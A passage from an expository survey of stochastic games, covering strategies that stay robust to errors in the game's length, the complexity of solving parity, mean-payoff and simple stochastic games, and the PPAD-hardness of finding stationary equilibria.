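By this measure, any two long games are close, even if one is ten times as long as the other. Adding up the differences over all stages would put those two games 1.8 apart, where the maximum is 2. It's easy to show that a strategy's payoff changes little if that sum is small. Neyman's results are stronger because they require only the largest single difference to be small.

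For finite zero-sum games in which both players see the state and the past actions, he proves that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if a set of valuations has a diameter below δ, each player has one strategy that is ε-optimal for all of them. The payoff from these strategies varies by at most ε across the set. The strategies can also be chosen to change gradually as the valuation changes.

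Exactly optimal strategies may have to change abruptly. Suppose a single player can take either 1 now and 0 at every later stage, or 0 now and 1 at every later stage. The first option yields w₁ and the second 1 − w₁, so the optimal action switches when w₁ passes 1/2, which corresponds to a mean length of two stages. An approximately optimal strategy can avoid the jump by steadily raising the probability of taking 1 now from 0 to 1 as w₁ goes from 0.45 to 0.55. The player then never loses more than 0.0125 of the optimal payoff, because the two options are almost equally good when w₁ is near 1/2.

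The proof improves on the simple cutoff by giving the later stages a value instead of ignoring them. Suppose a game almost always ends after one stage but lasts 1,000 stages with probability 0.001, or 10,000 stages with probability 0.0001. In both cases, about half of the weight falls on stage 1, and the rest is spread thinly over many later stages. Neyman's strategy first plays optimally in a short game that ends with a final payoff, equal to the uniform value of the state reached times the weight of the remaining stages. It then switches to a strategy that does well in every sufficiently long game.

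In the Big Match, player 1 would choose Bottom with probability 1/3 at stage 1 and, if the game is still open, switch to Blackwell and Ferguson's strategy. This one plan works for both versions of the length. Since non-increasing weights satisfy wₜ ≤ 1/t, finitely many plans of this kind cover all valuations. A player can move gradually from one plan to another by randomising between them, because a mixture of two ε-optimal strategies is also ε-optimal. The argument gives no formula for δ, so an analyst can't use it to work out how large an error is acceptable in a particular game.

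A robust strategy may need memory even though a strategy for one known valuation does not. In the Big Match, for example, no Markov strategy does well for all the averages over n stages with n ≥ 1/δ, although these averages are within δ of each other. Markov strategies are enough in one-player games, zero-sum games with perfect information, and irreducible games.

Neyman also proves the converse, that no robust strategies exist without a uniform value. In Ziliotto's game with a hidden state, for example, the value keeps oscillating as s goes to zero, even though the valuations get closer together, so no δ is small enough.

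### Robust equilibria

For players whose interests are not opposed, the corresponding condition is that a uniform equilibrium payoff exists. If a finite game has one, then for every ε > 0, finitely many regions cover all combinations of valuations, and each region has a strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium throughout the region and slightly beyond it. The profile's payoffs vary by at most ε within the region. This result applies, for instance, to all finite two-player games.

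The converse holds here too. Every finite game with three or more players therefore has a uniform equilibrium payoff if and only if approximate equilibria in these games can always survive small errors about time. Whether this is true remains an open question.

Neyman does not show that the players can move gradually from one equilibrium to another as the valuations change. Mixing two equilibria works in zero-sum games but can fail in other games. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but if each tosses a separate coin to choose a side, they collide half the time. With a shared signal, they can mix safely. Robust equilibria that change gradually therefore exist in every finite game if a mediator can send the players private recommendations during play.

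Requiring payoffs to stay stable is different from requiring strategies to stay approximately optimal. A player with no choices to make always plays optimally, but if the payoffs are the ever longer blocks of zeros and ones from the beginning of this report, their average keeps swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. A game that produces this stream needs infinitely many states to keep count of the blocks. Such swings matter if the game is part of a larger one, because players deciding whether to enter it need a reliable estimate of what it is worth.

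All these results concern errors in the weights. If the chance of stopping depends on the state or on what the players do, an error in that chance is an error in the transition probabilities. Neyman leaves robustness to such errors as an open problem.

### When the players can act more often

The number of stages also depends on how often the players act. A negotiation that lasts a year has 12 stages if the parties meet monthly and about 52 if they meet weekly. Sorin and Vigeral (2015), in *Operator Approach to Values of Stochastic Games with Varying Stage Duration*, shorten each stage to a fraction h of its original length and scale the payoffs, the chance that the state changes and the stopping probability by the same factor. If the original stopping probability is s, the zero-sum game with shorter stages has the same value as the original game with stopping probability

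s/(1 + s − sh).

For s = 0.1, acting ten times as often is equivalent to lowering the stopping probability to 0.092. In Renault's game this raises the value from 0.760 to 0.768, and even arbitrarily short stages would raise it only slightly above 0.768. The effect vanishes as s goes to zero, so the long-run value does not depend on the length of a stage. Sorin (2016), in *Limit Value of Dynamic Zero-Sum Games with Vanishing Stage Duration*, proves that under much more general time weights, the values also converge as the stages get shorter. This holds if both players see the state, or if neither sees it but both see all past actions. But in the second case, Novikov's example shows that the long-run value can depend on how often the players act.

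In the continuous-time version of these games, the players' actions affect only the rate at which the state changes, so no player can end the game at a chosen instant. According to Neyman, every finite game of this kind, with any number of players, has ε-equilibria that change gradually with the players' valuations. The players can produce the shared coin tosses they need with almost no loss of payoff, because the state is unlikely to change during the short time this takes.

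## How hard is it to solve endless two-player zero-sum games exactly?

In a finite zero-sum game with perfect information, where the players take turns, each player has an optimal stationary strategy that never randomises, even when the payoff is the long-run average. A computer could try all these strategies, but a player with two actions in each of 100 states has 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Researchers have long looked for an algorithm that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the game's description. In the autumn of 2026 they found one for games without chance moves, and an almost polynomial one for games with chance moves. Games with simultaneous moves are harder to solve exactly, partly because their values can be irrational.

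### Three games that translate into each other

Most of this work concerns three kinds of turn-based games.

- A *parity game* is the stochastic parity game of the previous section without chance moves. Even wins if the lowest state number that comes up infinitely often is even, and otherwise Odd wins.
- In a *mean-payoff game*, every move has a reward. Player 1 wants a high long-run average and player 2 a low one. The basic version is deterministic. The stochastic version also has *random positions*, which are states where chance picks the next state.
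- In a *simple stochastic game*, player 1 wants to reach a target, player 2 wants to prevent it, and there are random positions. The value is the probability that play reaches the target if both play well.

A parity game becomes a mean-payoff game if each state's number is replaced with a reward that outweighs the rewards for all higher numbers. With ten states, each numbered from 0 to 3, the rewards can be 1,000, −100, 10 and −1. If both players use stationary strategies, play eventually repeats a cycle of at most ten states. If the lowest number on the cycle is 1, the rewards add up to at most −100 + 9 · 10 = −10, so the average is negative and Odd wins.

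Zwick and Paterson, in *The complexity of mean payoff games on graphs*, turn mean-payoff games into simple stochastic games. One can first replace the long-run average with a discounted sum, using a small enough stopping probability s, and rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After each move, play stops with probability s, and if it stops, player 1 wins with probability equal to that move's reward. Player 1's probability of winning then equals the discounted sum.

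Simple stochastic games are mean-payoff games in which the target pays 1 forever and everything else pays 0. Conversely, *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) shows that an algorithm for simple stochastic games could be used to solve all stochastic mean-payoff games with polynomial extra work. This holds even if the rewards and probabilities have many digits, because random positions can produce such numbers from simple ones. For example, twenty coin tosses all land heads with a probability of about one in a million.

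A *pseudo-polynomial* algorithm runs in time polynomial in the numerical value of the rewards, so a reward of one million counts as a million rather than as seven digits. Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* that a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for games with any number of random positions would imply a polynomial one. Large numbers are therefore not what makes stochastic games hard. Bodirsky, Loho and Skomra (2024), in *Reducing Stochastic Games to Semidefinite Program Feasibility*, reduce all three kinds of games to a question about semidefinite programs, which generalise linear programs.

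### Short proofs for both answers

Suppose we want to decide whether a state's value is at least some number t. If it is, an optimal stationary strategy for player 1 proves it. Once this strategy is fixed, player 2 faces a one-player planning problem, which linear programming solves in polynomial time, so we can check that player 2 cannot push the value below t. If the value is less than t, an optimal strategy for player 2 proves it in the same way.

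The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof checkable in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof. Condon showed in 1992 that the question about simple stochastic games belongs to both. It is unlikely to be among the hardest problems in NP, because that would make NP and coNP the same class.

Jurdziński showed in 1998 that mean-payoff games even have a kind of proof that is unique. The values of a suitable discounted version can serve as this proof, because Shapley's equation has exactly one solution and is easy to check. Dorfman and Zwick's *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (October 2026) still describes deterministic mean-payoff games as one of the simplest combinatorial problems with this status and no known polynomial-time algorithm.

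### Strategy iteration

*Strategy iteration* improves one player's strategy step by step instead of trying all of them. Take a game with three states.

- In state A, player 1 can stop for a payoff of 0.3 or move to C.
- In state B, player 1 can stop for a payoff of 0.2 or toss a coin. Heads ends the game with a payoff of 1, and tails leads to A.
- In state C, player 2 can stop, which gives player 1 a payoff of 0.6, or move to B.

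The algorithm starts with any stationary strategy for player 1 and computes player 2's best reply and the resulting values. It then looks for an *improving switch*, a change to an action that would be worth more to player 1, given these values, than the one in the current strategy. It makes the switch and repeats the process until no improving switches remain.

| Round | Player 1's strategy | Player 2's best reply | Values of A, B and C | Improving switch |
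|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop in A, stop in B | Move to B | 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | Toss in B, worth ½ + ½ · 0.3 = 0.65 |
| 2 | Stop in A, toss in B | Stop | 0.3, 0.65, 0.6 | Move to C in A, worth 0.6 |
| 3 | Move to C in A, toss in B | Stop | 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 | None |

A switch never lowers the value of any state and raises at least one, so the algorithm cannot return to an earlier strategy. Since there are finitely many strategies, it must stop. The values then satisfy the equation for the whole game, so the last strategy is optimal.

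When payoffs are long-run averages, the algorithm also computes a *bias* for each state, which measures one-off gains, and uses it to choose between actions with equal averages. Without the bias, the algorithm could get stuck on a poor plan. Suppose that player 1 controls two states and in each can either stay and earn 0 or move to the other and earn 1. Staying in both states averages 0. Switching to moving in only one state earns a single 1, which doesn't affect the average, so neither change looks like an improvement. But moving in both states earns 1 at every stage.

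If several states have improving switches, the algorithm needs a rule for choosing among them. Howard's rule makes the best switch in every state at once. Zwick (2026), in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm*, notes that this works very well in practice and takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. But Friedmann and Fearnley found examples without discounting in which it takes exponentially many rounds, and Fearnley's examples have only one player.

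Zwick analyses a random rule with a much better guarantee. The algorithm removes a random action that the current strategy doesn't use, solves the smaller game in the same way, and then puts the action back. If switching to that action offers no improvement, the solution of the smaller game is also optimal in the full game. Otherwise the algorithm switches to it and starts again from the better strategy. If one player has n states with two actions in each, the expected number of switches is at most e^(2√n). For n = 100, this is about 500 million, compared with about 10³⁰ strategies.

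Disser, Loho and colleagues (2025), in *Lower bounds for ranking-based pivot rules*, say it is an open problem whether strategy iteration has a rule that solves parity games in polynomially many steps. A similar question arises for the simplex method, which solves linear programs by moving from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that OpenAI answered it negatively in November 2026 for methods that visit only exact corners, because on some polytopes even the shortest route is too long. That argument doesn't carry over to strategy iteration, where at most one switch per state is enough to turn any strategy into an optimal one and the difficulty is in finding the right switches.

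*The Simple Strategy-Iteration Method is Strongly Polynomial* (Mei, Sun and Ye, 2026) proves that this method takes a polynomial number of steps on deterministic discounted games in which no cycle contains moves by both players. The bound holds however small the stopping probability is, and the algorithm needs no information about whether the game has this structure.

### The algorithms of autumn 2026

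Here is how the best general guarantees for turn-based games changed.

| Game | Before October 2026 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity game | Quasipolynomial | Polynomial |
| Deterministic mean-payoff game | Pseudo-polynomial, or subexponential with randomisation | Polynomial |
| Mean-payoff game with a fixed number of random positions | Pseudo-polynomial | Polynomial |
| Mean-payoff game with any number of random positions | Subexponential with randomisation | Quasipolynomial |

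In 2017, Calude, Jain and three colleagues found an algorithm that solves parity games in *quasipolynomial* time, which grows only slightly faster than polynomial time. *Favorite Theorems* (2024) calls the result surprising. Dorfman and Zwick note that its techniques did not seem to help much with mean-payoff games.

OpenAI's preprints of October 2026 closed this gap. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. One of them finds all states with a value of at least 0 in any turn-based stochastic mean-payoff game with integer rewards and rational probabilities. According to Lu and colleagues, this algorithm is deterministic and takes 2^O((log(L+2))²) bit operations, where L is the input length.

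If the constant in the exponent is taken to be 1, an input of 1,024 bits would take about 1,024¹⁰ operations and one of 2,048 bits about 2,048¹¹. The exponent rises by one each time the input doubles, whereas for a polynomial it would stay the same. These operation counts are much too large for practical use, so the result matters mainly for what it shows about how hard the problem is.

The same algorithm yields exact values. Subtracting t from every reward lowers every value by t, so the algorithm can test whether a value is at least t. Repeated tests narrow the value down. Values in turn-based games are fractions whose denominators can be bounded in advance, so polynomially many tests are enough to find each value exactly.

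Lu, Xiao and Fang's November 2026 algorithm runs in *strongly polynomial* time for any fixed number k of random positions. This means that the number of arithmetic operations is polynomial in the numbers of states and moves and does not depend on the size of the rewards or probabilities.

The first part solves deterministic games with a given stopping probability. The algorithm keeps a strategy for each player. From each state, player 1's strategy guarantees player 1 a minimum payoff, player 2's strategy caps player 1's payoff, and the true value lies between these two bounds. In each round, the algorithm finds new strategies that at least halve the largest gap between the bounds. It finds them by adapting a search method from OpenAI's November proof that linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm.

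Repeated halving eventually brings the gap to zero because only certain gap sizes are possible. Suppose that every gap is a combination of the numbers 1 and 10¹⁰⁰ with whole-number coefficients between −20 and 20. A nonzero gap is then either between 1 and 20 or at least roughly 10¹⁰⁰. A few halvings bring it from the upper range to the lower one, and a few more bring it to zero. Lu and colleagues prove that the gaps in their games also fall into a limited number of such ranges. This number doesn't depend on the rewards or on how small the stopping probability is.

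The second part removes the random positions one at a time. In the three-state game above, the coin toss is the only random position. Replace it with a fixed payoff x, and let A(x) be the resulting value of state A. The coin toss is really worth ½ + ½A(x), so the correct x is the one for which

g(x) = ½ + ½A(x) − x

is zero. This function falls as x rises, so it has only one zero.

Instead of approximating x digit by digit, the algorithm solves the deterministic game with x as an unknown. From time to time it has to compare two quantities. In state C, for instance, player 2 needs to know whether x is more than 0.6. The algorithm then solves the game with x = 0.6, finds that A is worth 0.6, and computes g(0.6) = 0.2. Because this is positive, the correct x must be larger than 0.6, so player 2 stops in C. State A is therefore worth 0.6, and setting g(x) to zero gives x = 0.8, the value that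 strategy iteration found for B. (Lu and colleagues do this in discounted games, but the discount is left out here to keep the numbers simple.)

Each comparison may require solving a game with one fewer random position. Each additional random position therefore roughly squares the number of operations, and the total for k random positions is N^O(2^k), where N is two more than the number of states and moves combined. With ten random positions, the exponent is about a thousand times as large as with none.

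The third part chooses a stopping probability s small enough that the optimal strategies for the discounted game are also optimal for the long-run average. It finds such an s by bounding the coefficients of the relevant polynomials with the same argument about possible sizes. Although s may have to be exponentially small, the number of operations in the first two parts doesn't depend on it. The algorithm then solves the discounted game and computes the long-run averages of the resulting strategies from linear equations.

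For k = 0, the theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games, which settles the question that Dorfman and Zwick had listed as open a month earlier. Parity games can then also be solved in polynomial time by translating them into mean-payoff games. The translation can produce enormous rewards, so a pseudo-polynomial algorithm was not enough, but the number of digits in these rewards is still polynomial. Checking whether a system satisfies a formula of the modal μ-calculus, a language for describing how systems behave over time, also takes polynomial time because this problem is equivalent to solving parity games.

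For simple stochastic games, the new algorithm isn't always an improvement. Auger, Coucheney and Strozecki had already found a randomised method whose expected running time, 2^O(k) times a polynomial, grows much more slowly with k than the new algorithm's. For k ≥ 1, the new algorithm is an advance because it covers long-run averages with arbitrary rewards.

Nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games with an unrestricted number of random positions. Whether one exists was still a major open problem in November, according to *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026).

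### Why knowing the values may not be enough

In a discounted game, optimal strategies can be read directly from the values. With long-run averages, this can fail, as it did in Renault's game, even without randomness or simultaneous moves. Suppose player 1 can stay in state X and earn 0, or move to state Y and earn −1. The only move from Y leads back to X and also earns −1. Both states are worth 0, because player 1 can return to X and stay there. Staying and moving therefore both lead to a state worth 0, but a player who keeps moving averages −1.

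Dorfman and Zwick prove that finding optimal strategies for a deterministic mean-payoff game when its values are given is as hard as solving the game from scratch, up to a polynomial factor. Their proof converts an arbitrary game into one whose values are known. First, they add intermediate states from which player 1 can jump to any original state, with a very large penalty for each jump. A single jump has no effect on the long-run average, but repeated jumps greatly reduce player 1's average payoff. Every state now has the same value as the best state of the original game.

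The next step is to combine this game with a copy in which the rewards have the opposite sign and the players have swapped roles. Play alternates between the two, so the values cancel and every state has value exactly 0. Optimal strategies for the combined game still provide information about the original game, even though these values don't. One can forbid some of the moves, find optimal strategies again, and so work out optimal strategies for the original game step by step.

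Knowing an optimal strategy for one player doesn't make it easier to find one for the other. To show this, Dorfman and Zwick start from a game in which all values are 0 and give one player an exit that yields 0 forever. Always taking the exit is optimal for that player, but knowing this doesn't help find how the opponent should play against someone who stays.

Lu and colleagues' algorithm finds the strategies as well as the values, so recovering strategies in deterministic games now takes polynomial time. But Mamino proved a similar equivalence for stochastic mean-payoff games in 2017, so a polynomial-time method for recovering strategies in those games would also solve them in polynomial time, with any number of random positions.

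### When both players move at once

In a turn-based game, the values come from linear equations once one knows the optimal strategies. This fails when the players move simultaneously and have to randomise, as the earlier example with √17 showed. It also fails in this game, where player 1's only goal is to win.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Win with probability 1/3, otherwise play again | Lose |
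| **Bottom** | Lose | Win |

If the game is worth v, Top and Left are worth 1/3 + 2v/3. Player 1 chooses Top with the probability x that makes both columns equally good, so

x(1/3 + 2v/3) = 1 − x = v.

This simplifies to 2v² + 2v − 1 = 0, and the value is (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.366. This number is irrational, so it can't be written as a finite decimal or a ratio of integers. An exact algorithm can instead return the polynomial and an interval that contains the correct root but not the other.

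For this game, it's easy to decide whether the value is at least t by substituting t into the polynomial. But if chance first picks one of many such games, the value is an average of numbers involving different square roots, and sums of square roots can be very close. For example, √10 + √11 is about 6.4789 and √5 + √18 is about 6.4787. For longer sums, nobody knows whether a polynomial number of digits is always enough to tell which is larger, or even whether this comparison problem is in NP.

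Asadi and Chatterjee prove that deciding whether the value is at least t is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive number. PosSLP is hard because intermediate results can be huge. For example, starting from 2 and squaring 30 times gives a number with more than 300 million digits. They also prove an upper limit on the difficulty by showing that both a "yes" and a "no" are equivalent to the existence of real numbers that satisfy certain polynomial conditions.

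In 2011 Hansen, Koucký, Lauritzen, Miltersen and Tsigaridas found exact algorithms for simultaneous-move games that run in polynomial time if the number of states is fixed, even if the players have many actions. For turn-based games, fixing the number of random positions is enough.

Approximating the value avoids irrational numbers, but good strategies may still need extremely small probabilities. Suppose player 1 must win several copies of Renault's Top-and-Bottom game in a row. If the players choose Top and Right, or Bottom and Left, play moves to the next copy. If they choose Bottom and Right, player 1 loses the whole game, and if they choose Top and Left, play returns to the first copy. Player 1 wants to win with probability about 0.99.

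If player 2 always chooses Right, player 1 loses whenever they choose Bottom, so they can choose it in the last copy with a probability of at most about 10⁻². If player 2 switches to Left in the last copy only, player 1 wins each run through the copies with a probability of about 10⁻². The probability of choosing Bottom in the second-to-last copy must therefore be about a hundred times smaller, or 10⁻⁴. If player 2 chooses Left in the last two copies, player 1 wins a run with a probability of 10⁻⁶, so the limit for the third-to-last copy is 10⁻⁸. The exponent doubles with each additional copy. With 30 copies, the probability of choosing Bottom in the first one has about a billion zeros after the decimal point.

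A computer can't write out such a strategy in a reasonable time, but it can store a number like 10⁻⁸ as its exponent, −8, which is much shorter. Frederiksen and Miltersen used this idea in 2013 to give short descriptions of nearly optimal strategies for reaching a target, but checking a description required solving another problem in NP.

Asadi and Chatterjee have removed this extra step. They prove that approximating the value is in *TFNP*, the class of search problems whose solutions always exist and can be checked in polynomial time. The result also covers games with long-run average payoffs, where nearly optimal strategies may need infinite memory, as in the Big Match. For these games, they approximate the value through discounted games whose stopping probabilities are so small that writing them out would also take exponentially many digits.

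Membership in TFNP doesn't mean a solution can be found quickly. Turn-based games are a special case of simultaneous-move games, and their values are fractions with bounded denominators, so a close enough approximation would identify those values exactly. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the values of simultaneous-move games would therefore also solve simple stochastic games, which are turn-based.

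## How hard is it to find an equilibrium when interests are not opposed?

By Fink's theorem, every finite discounted game has a stationary equilibrium, but the proof gives no procedure for finding one. Value iteration is such a procedure for two-player zero-sum games. For other games, no known algorithm finds even an approximate stationary equilibrium in polynomial time in every case, and there probably is none. The evidence is that the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems that Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

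### Finding another end of a line

PPAD is defined by a problem called *End of the Line*, about a huge graph whose vertices are all strings of n bits. One short program computes a candidate successor for each vertex, and another computes a candidate predecessor. An arrow runs from u to v if v is u's candidate successor and u is v's candidate predecessor. Each vertex therefore has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of paths, cycles and isolated vertices. The vertex 00…0 has an arrow out but none in. The task is to find any other vertex where a path starts or ends.

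With n = 3, the graph might consist of the paths 000 → 110 → 011 and 100 → 111, a cycle through 001 and 010, and the isolated vertex 101. The solutions are 011, 100 and 111.

A solution always exists, because the path from 00…0 has to finish somewhere. Following the arrows leads to it, but with n = 100 the path may have about 10³⁰ steps. An end of any other path also counts as a solution. Requiring the end of the path that starts at 00…0 would make the problem PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as every problem in NP.

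A search problem belongs to PPAD if one can translate it into End of the Line in polynomial time. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if every problem in PPAD translates into it in polynomial time. Two groups of researchers proved in the 2000s that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-complete.

A polynomial-time algorithm for one PPAD-complete problem could be used to solve them all in polynomial time. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. The evidence of hardness is weaker than for NP-complete problems, and PPAD-complete problems are unlikely to be NP-hard, because NP would then equal coNP. PPAD-completeness also concerns the worst case, so an algorithm may still work well on the games that people want to solve.

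PPAD-ETH is the stronger conjecture that End of the Line takes exponential time, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a similar conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, by publishing faster algorithms. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that these algorithms save only logarithmic factors in the exponent. PPAD-ETH allows such savings, so the refutation does not contradict it.

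### From an equilibrium to a line

A one-shot game is a stochastic game with one state and no future, so finding stationary equilibria is at least as hard as solving one-shot games. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* shows that it is no harder if a small error is acceptable. The error can be as small as 1/L, where L is written in binary, so each further digit of accuracy adds only a few bits to the input.

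The proof uses a function f that shifts each player's probabilities towards better actions. To the probability of each action in each state, f adds the amount the player would gain by always choosing that action in that state and changing nothing else. Losses count as zero. f then rescales the probabilities in each state so that they sum to one. If a player chooses two actions with probability 0.5 each and always choosing the first would gain 0.2, the new probabilities are 0.7/1.2 ≈ 0.58 and 0.5/1.2 ≈ 0.42.

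At an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, so f leaves the strategies unchanged. Conversely, if f leaves the strategies unchanged, no player can gain by changing their behaviour in a single state. With the other players' strategies fixed, this implies that no player can gain by changing it in several states either.

We can search for such a point by following a path. For simplicity, we assume that the strategy profiles form a triangle. We divide it into tiny triangles and label each of their corners 1, 2 or 3 according to the direction in which f moves it. A tiny triangle with all three labels contains a point that f hardly moves. We call a side with the labels 1 and 2 a door. A tiny triangle with all three labels has exactly one door, and any other has two or none. Going through the doors therefore traces out paths, which can end inside the large triangle only at an approximate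 equilibrium.

The tiny triangles must be small enough that f hardly varies within one of them. For n players, m states, at most A actions per player and state, and payoffs of at most R, the paper proves that f stretches distances by a factor of at most

9nm²A²R/s².

With two players, 100 states, two actions, payoffs up to 1 and s = 0.01, this is 7.2 billion. The number of cells is extremely large, but each cell's address needs only a moderate number of digits, as End of the Line requires.

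Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, also prove membership in PPAD and explain why it was not obvious. A player's expected payoff is a linear function of their own probabilities in a one-shot game, but not in a stochastic game, where an action also affects how often the player returns to the same state. In the earlier coordination game, Top and Left pay 1 and continue with probability 1/2. If player 2 always chooses Left and player 1 chooses Top with probability x, the expected total is 2x/(2 − x). This is 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, but 2/3 at x = 1/2, where a linear function would give 1.

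Finding an equilibrium in games with payoffs of this kind can be harder than PPAD in general. But Jin and colleagues show that in stochastic games, as a player gradually shifts probability from one action to another in a single state, the payoff either only rises or only falls, at a rate within known bounds. Many techniques for linear payoffs therefore still work.

### Building circuits out of states

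The argument from one-shot games does not apply to turn-based games, because with only one state and one player to move, that player takes the best action. Backward induction also solves turn-based games in polynomial time if the number of stages is fixed. But stationary equilibria are hard to find even in turn-based games. Jin and colleagues prove this for games with many players, each of whom controls one state and has nonzero rewards in at most four states.

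*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that, for some constant ε > 0, it is PPAD-hard to find a stationary profile from which no player can gain more than ε, whatever the starting state, even with two players and a discount factor of 1/2. The difficulty comes from requiring the same behaviour on every visit to a state, since players who can count stages could cut the game off and work backwards. Long games are not the cause, because play lasts two stages on average with this discount factor.

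Hansen and Nie's 2025 paper has a simpler proof, which starts from a puzzle that Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Pure-Circuit*. Each node of a circuit takes the value 0, 1 or "undecided", and three kinds of gates restrict the values:

- NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a 0 or 1 to both outputs, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

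Outputs can feed back into earlier gates, so the values can't always be worked out one gate at a time. For example, if a NOT gate's output is also its input, that value can only be undecided. PURIFY prevents the trivial solution in which every node is undecided. Finding values that satisfy all the gates is PPAD-complete.

To turn the circuit into a game, Hansen and Nie make each node a state in which one player chooses between actions 0 and 1. The node has the value 0 if the probability of action 1 is below about 0.05, the value 1 if it is above about 0.93, and is undecided otherwise. If the player chooses action 1, the other player earns 1. All other payoffs at these nodes are 0.

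In a NOT gate, player 2 controls the input and player 1 controls the output. At the output, action 0 moves play to the input state, where player 1 earns 1 if player 2 chooses action 1. Action 1 gives player 1 a fixed reward at the next stage, say 0.65, after which nobody earns anything. If player 2 chooses action 1 with probability p, moving to the input state is worth at least p to player 1 and, counting all later rewards, at most p + 1/3. If p is above 0.93, player 1 prefers moving there to the fixed 0.65 and chooses action 0. If p is below 0.05, moving there is worth less than 0.39, so player 1 chooses action 1, and in both cases the output is the opposite of the input.

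PURIFY uses two such comparisons with different fixed rewards, and so different thresholds. A probability p can be close to at most one threshold, so at least one output is clear. An equilibrium of the whole game gives values that solve the circuit.

The proof works for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, or about 0.0006, with payoffs between 0 and 1. Daskalakis and colleagues had not specified their constant. The hardness proof does not rule out a fast algorithm that finds equilibria to within 0.01.

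Approximate equilibria are easier to find in two-player one-shot games. For any fixed ε, quasipolynomial-time algorithms can find an ε-equilibrium, and Deng and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for ε of about 0.31. In stochastic games, by contrast, a quasipolynomial-time algorithm for ε = 0.0005 would make every problem in PPAD solvable in quasipolynomial time.

### When only the average gain matters

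The results so far concern *perfect* equilibria, where the limit on gains applies from every starting state. A weaker condition limits only the average gain when the starting state is random. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, the average gain can be 0.001 even if the gain from one state is 1. A few gates in the circuit could then be wrong, so a solution of the game might not solve the circuit.

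If the permitted average gain shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of states, every gate still has to work. For a constant ε, the proof needs circuits that remain hard to solve even if a small fraction of the gates can be ignored. In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that such circuits exist. They called the conjecture "PCP for PPAD", after *probabilistically checkable proofs*, because if every wrong solution violates a fixed fraction of the gates, checking a few random gates is likely to expose it.

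Daskalakis and colleagues therefore had three results for two-player turn-based games with discount factor 1/2, and one of them depended on the conjecture.

| Where the limit on gains applies | Permitted gain | PPAD-hard? |
|---|---|---|
| From every starting state | A small constant | Yes |
| On average over starting states | A constant divided by the number of states | Yes |
| On average over starting states | A small constant | If PCP for PPAD holds |

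OpenAI's October 2026 release removes the condition. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a "quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD" among its results, and Deng and colleagues cite it as a proof of the conjecture. "Quasilinear" means that the length of the translated problem grows only slightly faster than the length of the original End of the Line problem. Daskalakis and colleagues need only a polynomial-time translation, so the new theorem is stronger than their result requires. All three rows of the table are now "yes", though *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (October 2026) still describes the third result as conditional.

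Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, study circuits whose nodes take any value between 0 and 1. They prove that these can be solved in polynomial time if more than a fifth of the gates may fail. If every gate must work, the problem is still easy when each may be off by 1/6 or more, but it is PPAD-complete for any smaller constant error.

### Why a mediator does not help

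In a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, the players must decide whether to obey the mediator before they see the recommendations. In a one-shot game, such an equilibrium is much easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. The unknowns are the probabilities that the mediator recommends each combination of actions, and the requirement that no player gains by committing to a fixed action instead is a set of linear inequalities in those probabilities. Linear programming can therefore find an equilibrium in polynomial time.

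A stationary mediator in a stochastic game draws a new recommendation at every stage, using only the current state. An action's value depends on the values of later states, which depend on the mediator's probabilities in those states, so the equilibrium inequalities contain products of unknowns.

In a turn-based game, only one player has a choice in each state, so the mediator's recommendation is a randomised action for that player. Recommendations at different stages are independent once the states are known. Every stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore also a stationary Nash equilibrium, and all the hardness results carry over.

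This left open whether coarse correlated equilibria are hard to find only because they coincide with Nash equilibria in these examples. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that they are hard to find even in games where the two differ. In the two-player games it studies, both players' actions affect the rewards, but only one player, the controller, controls the transitions between states. Real correlation is possible in these games, yet finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-complete, even with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor that is at least 1/16 and less than 1.

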